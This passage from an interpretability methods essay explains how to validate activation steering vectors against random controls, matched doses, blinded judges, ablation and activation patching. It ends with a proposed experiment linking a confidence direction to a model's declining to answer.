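The random vector alone reduced the share of social events by 6.58 points (95% interval from 1.92 to 11.16). Adding this change to the differences from the random vector gives the effects against no steering:

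up: −6.58 + 23.70 = +17.12

down: −6.58 − 17.78 = −24.36.

The first figure differs from the 17.13 in the table only through rounding.

Steering down seems more powerful than steering up when both are compared with unsteered stories, but less powerful when both are compared with the random vector. The disturbance from adding a vector explains the difference. If any vector of this length tends to reduce the share of social events, the disturbance works against steering up and adds to steering down. Comparing with the random vector subtracts the disturbance, which makes the upward effect larger and the downward effect smaller.

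Comparing steering up with steering down gives a second estimate of the specific effect and the disturbance. It doesn't use the random vector, so it doesn't depend on which one the researchers drew. Half the difference between +17.13 and −24.36 gives a specific effect of 20.7 points, and half their sum gives a disturbance of −3.6 points. This disturbance is smaller in size than the −6.58 from the random vector but well within its interval. If −3.6 is more accurate, the random vector overstated the disturbance, which would explain why steering up still looks stronger than steering down in the last column. A share also can't fall below zero, which limited how far steering down could lower it.

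At strength 8, the choice of comparison matters more because it changes whether steering up appears to work. Steering up raised the share by 3.60 points over no steering, with an interval from −1.28 to 8.52, so the increase could have been due to chance. Compared with the random vector, the share was 6.65 points higher, with an interval from 1.91 to 11.14, which excludes zero.

The disturbance would have been hard to spot by reading the stories. At strength 16, stories written with the random vector were about as long as unsteered ones (1,201 tokens on average versus 1,212) and contained about as many events (9.0 versus 9.1). The annotator flagged none as degenerate. This particular vector may therefore have affected the plot in a specific way, in addition to any general damage.

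A pilot with Gemma 4 31B showed the opposite weakness of random controls, which is that they can do far less damage than the steering vector. At strength 8, the share of social events fell by 11.68 points with steering up and by 13.88 with steering down. Most of the stories were degenerate, 22 of 30 in one condition and 29 of 30 in the other. At strength 16, both signs reduced the share by 23.67 points, because no steered story contained a recognisable event and the researchers scored them all as zero. Someone who had steered only downward might have reported perfect control over social events. Steering in the opposite direction revealed the problem, but the random vectors would not have. They had the same length as the steering vector and produced no degenerate stories at any strength.

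### How many random directions are enough

Jung and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the comparisons with the random vector at strength 16. These p-values account for variation between stories but not between random vectors, because only one was used. Testing another thousand stories would give a more precise estimate of that vector's effect but would not show what effect a different random vector would have. The researchers themselves call the single vector a limited control.

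To find out whether a steering vector does more than random vectors in general, researchers need a sample of them. The simplest test ranks the effects. With K random vectors,

p = (1 + number of random vectors with an effect at least as large) / (K + 1).

If the steering vector were no different from a random one, each of the K + 1 vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The steering vector would then come first by luck with probability 1/(K + 1), and the p-value cannot be smaller than that. With one random vector the minimum is 0.5, however wide the gap. With three it is 0.25, and with five it is 0.17. A p-value of 0.05 requires

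1/(K + 1) ≤ 0.05, so K ≥ 19.

With 19 sham vectors, the steering vector must have a larger effect than all of them for the p-value to be 0.05. With 99, up to four could match or exceed its effect and the p-value would still be 0.05 or less.

Jung and colleagues ran into the same limit in an analysis of their probes that compared their data with 10,000 random resamples. The smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Because they were making 1,300 comparisons, the strictest threshold after correction was 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004. They acknowledge that no result could have been significant.

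Testing 19 random vectors need not take 19 times as much computation, because a team can generate fewer stories with each vector. A team able to generate 2,000 stories could produce 100 with the steering vector and 100 with each of the 19 random ones, and a team with less computing power could produce 20 with each. The test remains valid as long as every vector gets the same number of stories, but averages over fewer stories are noisier, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

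*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) shows how much the effects of random vectors can differ. The paper describes a way to steer with three vectors at once, which Deng tested on Qwen3.5-4B with two prompts, one about the trolley problem and one about a public relations crisis. Deng listed the 50 tokens that each of the six vectors promoted most on its own, then tested whether steering with all three vectors for a prompt made those tokens more probable across 50 variants of that prompt. It did in 77% of the variants on average. With three sets of random vectors, the average was 48%, but individual results ranged from 10% to 76%.

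The three random sets raised the probability of the utilitarian vector's tokens in 35, 38 and 5 of the 50 variants, while the real vectors raised it in 44. If Deng had tried only one random set, the control rate could have been 76% or 10%, and the real vectors' 88% would have looked slightly better or much better. Testing 50 variants did not prevent this because they all came from the same scenario, and a vector that makes certain tokens less likely in one variant will probably do so in most of the others.

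Deng attributes the difference between 77% and 48% to the meaning of the real vectors. The average supports this, but the individual comparisons are weaker evidence. One random set beat the real vectors on the empathy tokens (32 variants against 29), and another beat them on the minimalism tokens (38 against 35). On each of the other four lists, the real vectors ranked first out of four, which gives a p-value of 0.25. These results can't be combined as independent evidence, because the three vectors for each prompt acted together on the same 50 variants.

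Researchers could learn more from a few random vectors by assuming that their effects follow a bell curve. For the utilitarian tokens, however, the random results average 52% with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so the real result of 88% is only about one standard deviation above the average. Three values are also too few to check whether the bell curve is a reasonable assumption.

### Equal length and equal tuning

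Sham feedback should give participants as much apparent success as real feedback. Similarly, a control vector should match the steering vector, starting with its length. Researchers often report the strength α without rescaling the vector, so the same α can mean weak steering in one experiment and strong steering in another.

Wu and colleagues examined this problem in an audit of 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With unscaled vectors and a fixed layer and α, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. But the length of the added vector varied from 12% to 27% of the length of the activation, with no clear relation to the size of the model. Some models were therefore getting more than twice the relative dose of others. The audit recommends setting the dose as a fraction c of the activation's length:

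h′ = h + c‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If an activation has length 50 and c is 0.2, the added vector has length 10 whatever the original length of v.

After this correction, and with the layer and strength chosen separately for each model, the trend was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate trend is still possible. The original trend depended on unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and strength, and a particular way of measuring the output, and correcting any one of these removed it.

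Equal length does not guarantee an equal functional dose, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge and the Gemma pilot shows. Researchers could instead match vectors by how much they degrade the text. Ong and colleagues do something similar by finding the widest range of strengths at which each behaviour's vector leaves the text intact. Comparing a steering vector first with controls of equal length, then with controls that degrade the text equally, would show whether the conclusion depends on how dose is defined.

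The layer and strength also need equal treatment. When the researchers in the audit steered two thirds of the way through the network at a fixed strength, 25% to 88% of concepts passed the controls, depending on the model. When they chose the settings on some concepts and tested them on others, 71% to 100% passed. The two analyses used different procedures, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Still, steering worked best about four fifths of the way through in every Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters, which suggests the original layer was too early for all of them.

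Choosing the best setting biases the comparison if you do it only for the steering vector. Suppose that neither the steering vector nor a random vector has a real effect at any of 40 layers, but noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 40 results for either vector will be about 4.3 points above zero on average. A steering vector tested at all 40 layers would therefore usually beat a random vector tested at only one.

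Testing on new prompts, as Xu did after searching the layers on 100 prompts, removes the part of this advantage that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from real differences between layers. A random vector may have a small real effect at one layer, and an experimenter who never tests it there will underestimate what random vectors can do. The rank test also assumes that the steering vector and its controls go through the same procedure. Each random vector should therefore get its own search, using the same prompts, layers and strengths, before the final comparison.

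Jung and colleagues chose the layer where their probe for social events was most accurate, and added the random vector there too. They also chose OLMo for the main experiment after the pilot showed that the vector worked in OLMo but not in Gemma. The main experiment's 100 random seeds included all 30 from the OLMo pilot. The main result is therefore not an independent confirmation of the pilot, and it may overstate how well the method works on models that were not selected for their pilot results.

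### Judges who do not know the condition

Blinding the judge matters as much as in a clinical trial, though blinding the model matters little. A judge who knows that a story comes from the "social" condition may count a quarrel as a turning point when they would otherwise have ignored it. Jung and colleagues withheld the condition, strength and seed from their annotator and randomised the task identifiers. Xu had 15 people rate answers without knowing which ones were steered. Their ratings agreed moderately well with those of the language model that judged the main experiment (rank correlation 0.66), and the people too rated the analogies higher in steered answers than in ordinary ones.

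A blinded judge can still make systematic mistakes. People accepted 91.9% of the main events that Jung and colleagues' annotator had found in unsteered OLMo stories, but nobody checked its annotations of steered stories. If it tends to miss social events in slightly awkward prose, some of the random vector's 6.58-point effect could come from those missed events. Using a second judge from another model family, as Ong and colleagues did, helps if the two models make different mistakes. People should also check a sample from every condition, including the random one.

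The text may also reveal which condition produced it. Xu found that strong steering could make the model fixate on the word "Imagine", and anyone who had read a few such answers would recognise the rest. Researchers could ask judges to guess the condition, as trials ask participants, but the guesses would be harder to interpret. Judges might identify the social condition because the stories are full of alliances and betrayals, which are the intended effect. If they identify it from repeated phrases or broken sentences instead, they may be scoring the damage caused by steering, and researchers should then compare the steered text with control text that is equally damaged.

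## From an effective steering vector to a feature the model uses

A steering vector that outperforms a full set of control directions has a real effect on the model. Suppose a vector built from cautious and incautious answers makes a model decline more questions than any random vector does. Researchers may want to conclude that the vector works by making the model more cautious, that the model needs this feature to decline questions, or that this feature leads the model to decline when nobody is steering it. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

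### Meaning or answer letter

To test whether a vector acts through its supposed meaning, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and changed how the model had to answer. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in particular circumstances. When they built the vectors, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a vector meant to move judgments from taboo to expected also moved them from A to C. The researchers then reassigned the letters on new questions. If A stood for expected and C for normal, a vector that encoded the idea of "expected" would favour A, while one that encoded the letter would still favour C.

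They steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how much the log-probability of the target option rose relative to the option the vector was supposed to move away from. They did this once for the original letters and once for the original meanings, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length:

| A, B and C stand for | Shift following the letters | Shift following the meanings |
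|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Three of the new letterings swap two labels and leave the third in place, so they can be used to split the effect roughly between letters and meanings. A vector that acted only on letters would produce no average shift by meaning across these three, because the gains and losses cancel, and the reverse holds for a vector that acted only on meanings. The actual averages are 3.63 by letter and 0.92 by meaning, which add up to 4.55, close to the 4.63 under the original lettering. About four fifths of the effect therefore seems to have followed the letters.

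In this test, each letter always had the same place in the list, so the vector might have favoured the last option rather than the letter C. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect followed the letter, or the symbol that replaced it, more than the place in the list. A vector built with C as the target also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly. The effect followed the letter more than the option's meaning in three of the models, and the reverse was true in Qwen2.5 7B.

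Almost all of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues isolated the directions to which the probabilities of the letters were most sensitive. These directions made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing them did not make the vector's effect match the meanings any better, so the letter effect had not been masking a stronger effect on judgment.

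Results on other tasks varied. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the letters outweighed the meanings on average, again with Qwen as the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, OK or good, the meanings outweighed the letters under every new lettering. Researchers can't tell from a gain under the original lettering whether the letters or the meanings mattered more.

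A gain on multiple-choice questions also does not guarantee a change in free text. Gao and colleagues tested vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in written answers (−0.13 on the judges' scale, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it made written answers more sycophantic by 1.11 points.

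### Several features at once

Under Woodward's conditions, a clean intervention affects the behaviour only through the feature being tested. Steering sets the activations directly, which avoids the upstream causes that complicate neurofeedback. But the vector may contain several features, and the steered activations may be unlike any the model normally computes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists both problems as possible reasons steering often fails.

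Ong and colleagues found that the side effects of steering were often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. If two vectors merely shared a feature, each should push both behaviours the same way, so a shared feature can't fully explain these side effects. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one researchers add, which helps explain why it predicted side effects poorly. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not reliably predict its effect on refusals.

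When researchers suspect a particular overlap, they can remove it. If u is a direction of length 1 for the competing feature, the remaining part of the steering vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) applies this method to two kinds of confidence in Gemma 4 31B, the model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its answer probabilities. Steering with only the part of the stated-confidence direction perpendicular to the answer-probability direction still changed how often the model declined to answer, mainly when the steering lowered confidence. The shared part therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the perpendicular part could still overlap with some other feature.

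### Activations outside their usual range

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under mild assumptions, almost no steered activation is one that a prompt could produce. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, and each yields one set of activations, so almost any shift produces activations that match none of these sets. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activations at one token will almost surely fail to match them at the next. This is a good reason not to assume that users could obtain steered behaviour by prompting. But the proof concerns exact matches, so it applies even to shifts too small to affect any answer. It does not show whether steered activations differ enough from normal ones to mislead an experimenter.

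In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this distance for three common methods, including adding a difference between averages. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. The researchers call this shift harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it works through a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs.

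They illustrate the danger with a small network that receives four activations, a, b, c and d, and has three units. Each unit computes a sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2: b − 0.5

unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Two natural activations belong to class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two belong to class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages gives a steering vector of (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

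| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering turns both "B" answers into "A". For (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural class A input. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. Moving the activations to the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), would not help, because that leaves every unit at zero and the network answers "B".

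*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related problem in a language model. Some of the model's activations led it to predict numbers centred on 300, and others led it to predict numbers centred on 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from one set towards the other gave predictions that were centred on 500 but spread much too widely. Steering along the curve where the natural activations lay kept the standard deviation close to 100.

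Researchers can check for such departures by measuring how far an altered activation lies from the average, scaled by the natural variation in each direction. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that flags any activation whose distance exceeds 2. But a fixed threshold is risky in many dimensions. If activations with 4,096 numbers follow a bell curve, a typical natural one lies about √4,096 = 64 units from the average, so a threshold of 2 would flag practically all of them. Comparing steered activations with natural ones from new prompts avoids this problem.

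### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that keeps the activations within their usual range may be one of many that work. In the earlier toy model with two activations, (2, 2) and (0, 2) had the same effect on the output because the model ignored the first entry. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this happens in real models too. For a small push, the change in the output is approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then

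J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Whenever one such v₀ exists, there are infinitely many.

Their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B support a weaker conclusion. When they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, the classifiers' scores changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the models' scores for possible next tokens changed considerably. For formality in Llama, steering moved these scores by a distance of 119, and the extra vector moved them by a further 64. In Qwen the figures were 44 and 41. The extra vector therefore affected the later layers, and the classifiers must have failed to detect much of its effect.

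Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors built by two different methods. Some pairs were close to perpendicular, and one pair pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the classifiers' scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. Similar scores could mean that both vectors worked, or that neither did much. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that refusal vectors derived by different methods act through a shared circuit, which is a reason to expect that both work in some cases. If so, the effect comes from the part of each vector that the circuit responds to, and the rest of the vector is little evidence of how the model represents refusal.

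### What ablation can show

Steering tests whether adding a vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour on the prompts tested. Even if it is, the model may normally produce the behaviour in another way, just as tapping a knee can make the leg kick but doesn't show what moves the leg when we walk.

Ablation tests necessity, or whether the behaviour suffers when the feature is missing. For a direction u of length 1, researchers replace the activations h with

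h − (h · u)u + mu,

where m is zero or some neutral value. If this disrupts the behaviour and ablating random directions does not, the behaviour depends on something along u. That could be a general requirement, such as recognising that a question has multiple options, rather than the feature that decides between them.

The choice of m can change the result. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value on their scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer:

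λ = (replacement value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint).

The midpoint is halfway between the values for two matched statements. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and λ = 2 on the false one, which doubles it. If the experimenter averages over both statements, the two effects may cancel and the neuron may look unimportant. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the signal in both cases.

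Backup pathways can also make a feature look unnecessary, because they compensate when it is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in the small language model GPT-2. When three heads that copy a name into the answer were removed, other heads that had contributed little began to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds compensation across many later layers of several models, though it is imperfect and noisy.

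Removing one head at a time is also a poor way to find the backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one, a known backup came ahead of another head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on. Of the ten later heads they could test in the same circuit, seven followed their straight-line rule, and all seven already opposed the main heads' signal in the intact model. Either way, researchers who see little effect from an ablation should also remove the likely backups before concluding that the model does not need the feature.

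### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Even if a model needs a feature and responds to steering along it, the feature might not carry the differences between inputs that normally change the model's behaviour. To test for such mediation, researchers swap activations between matched inputs, a method called activation patching. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), they save one component's activation as the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where a landmark is.

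Researchers can also swap only the part of the activation along a direction v of length 1. To insert the value from input A into a run on input B, they use

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

The model's response to A determines the size of the change, so nobody has to choose a steering strength. The combination may still be unnatural, because a value typical of A may never occur with the rest of B's activations.

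Two swaps can measure how much of a difference in behaviour passes through the signal. Suppose that a model's log-odds of declining are −2 on an easy question and 3 on a hard one, a difference of 5. Inserting the hard question's signal into the easy run raises the log-odds from −2 to 2. Giving the model the hard question while holding the signal at its easy value raises them only from −2 to −1. The signal then carries 4 of the 5 units, and other routes carry 1. If the two effects did not add up to 5, the signal and the other routes would be interacting.

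Some researchers estimate mediation by regression instead. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector on 500 multiple-choice questions where option 5 meant declining to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. In their regression, a shift of confidence from option 5 to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect. But they computed this confidence from the probabilities of the five options, and the model always chose the most probable one. The shift is therefore almost equivalent to the decision and can't show which earlier signal produced it.

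### The dispute over misleading swaps

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along a direction can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect it but is always zero. Suppose x = 1 and we swap in values from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output a perfect swap would give, yet h₃ has not changed. The output changed because the swap used the difference in h₁ between the two runs to set h₂ to 2.

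They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence named two people and ended just as one of them was giving something to the other, whose name the model had to supply. If John was handing over some milk after a shopping trip with Mary, the right answer was Mary. Using an optimisation method, the researchers found a direction in one block of layer 8 that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the block's entire hidden activation strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the block's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

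Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test can also reject a good direction. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out h₃ alone. Keeping only the part that affects the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculated that a swap along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, or two fifths, so the test would favour the misleading direction.

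These figures depend on leaving the shortened vectors at their reduced length. The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling them to that length, both swaps bring the output to 5. The test then can't distinguish the directions, so the toy network doesn't support relying on the test alone.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues make two further criticisms of the experiments. Although the swap in GPT-2 reduced the preference by 46.7%, it flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three components with effects of this size would together change it. The second criticism concerns a factual recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction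 may only produce one particular answer, so Wu and colleagues ask for many training examples and separate test examples.

The comparison with the whole block holds up best against these objections. If swapping all of a block's activation does not change the answer, the block as a whole is probably not passing on the information, though it might still contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because their results would imply such a pair in many blocks.

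### A design for one feature

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is a good starting point for a fuller test because it links one feature, confidence, to one behaviour, declining to answer. Researchers could hypothesise that a direction at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, read just before the answer, represents confidence in the best option, and that low values make the model decline. Before the experiment, they would choose the steering strengths, the outcome measures and the smallest effect that matters, perhaps a change of 10 percentage points in the rate of declining. A null result would count against the hypothesis only if its uncertainty interval excluded an effect of that size. They would use separate sets of questions to build the vector, choose the settings and run the final test.

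The number of the option for declining needs to vary across questions. Kumaran and colleagues balanced options 1 to 4 among the questions they used to build the vector, but option 5 always meant declining, so their vector could have acted partly on the number 5. Varying the number while building the vector should weaken the link between declining and the number 5, and varying it again during the final test would show whether any of that link remains. Some test questions should also let the model answer or decline in its own words.

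The readout must then predict confidence on new questions, measured in a separate run with no option to decline. In the original study, probes just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in confidence based on probabilities and 39% in stated confidence. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, explained almost none of either. That earlier position is a useful check because a readout that worked there would be responding to the question alone. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so the hypothesis must specify which one it concerns.

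For steering, the researchers would use at least 19 random directions, vectors for unrelated concepts, and vectors built from shuffled labels. They would run the same search for the best settings on each. They would also keep the steering no larger than the natural difference between confident and unconfident questions, and compare the steered activations with natural ones.

Ablation would set the readout to the same neutral value on every question. This might not change how often the model declines to answer overall, but if the model uses the feature, its decisions should depend less on how confident it was in the separate run. The researchers would compare this drop in dependence with the effect of ablating random directions, then repeat the test with likely backups removed.

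The swap test needs pairs that differ in confidence but in little else. Each question in the dataset has one wrong option that resembles the right answer and one that is unrelated to it. The researchers could create a second version of each question by replacing the similar option with another unrelated one, which should make the right answer easier to pick. Swapping the readout between the two versions should move each version's rate of declining toward the other's, without changing which real answer the model prefers. Swapping the entire activation would show how much of the difference passes through that layer and position.

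A common score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the model does what the hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that testing every pair is often impractical, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample. The sample should include pairs with equal confidence, for which the hypothesis predicts no change.

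The researchers would also measure unrelated behaviours, such as answer length, refusals of harmful requests and accuracy when the model has to choose an answer. They would need this accuracy measure because steering could make the model decline by impairing its knowledge. In the original study, steering raised the share of questions the model answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The drop may only mean that the model attempted harder questions, which a test without the option to decline could confirm.

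Finally, they would repeat the whole test on a new set of questions without changing the vector or the settings. The results could support quite different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The readout works, but steering does no more than the control directions | The direction is a marker of confidence. It may also be a causal target if the steering was too weak or at the wrong layer. |
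| Steering favours or avoids a particular option number, whatever it stands for | The vector acts on the answer format, not on confidence. |
| Steering follows the meaning, but ablation and swapping have no effect | Researchers can control declining with this vector, but have no evidence that the model normally uses the direction. |
| Steering and ablation work, but swapping does not | The model needs something along the direction, but natural differences in confidence may reach the decision by another route. |
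| Steering and swapping work, but ablation has little effect | The direction can carry confidence to the decision, and other pathways can replace it. |
| All three work, but unrelated behaviours change as much | The direction represents something broader than confidence, or several features together. |
| All three work, unrelated behaviours stay stable, and new questions give the same result | The direction is a causal target for declining in this model, on questions of this kind. |

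The conclusion could also depend on the answer format. If every test succeeded on multiple-choice questions but steering had no effect on written answers, as with the Llama 2 refusal vector, the researchers could claim a causal target only for multiple-choice answers.
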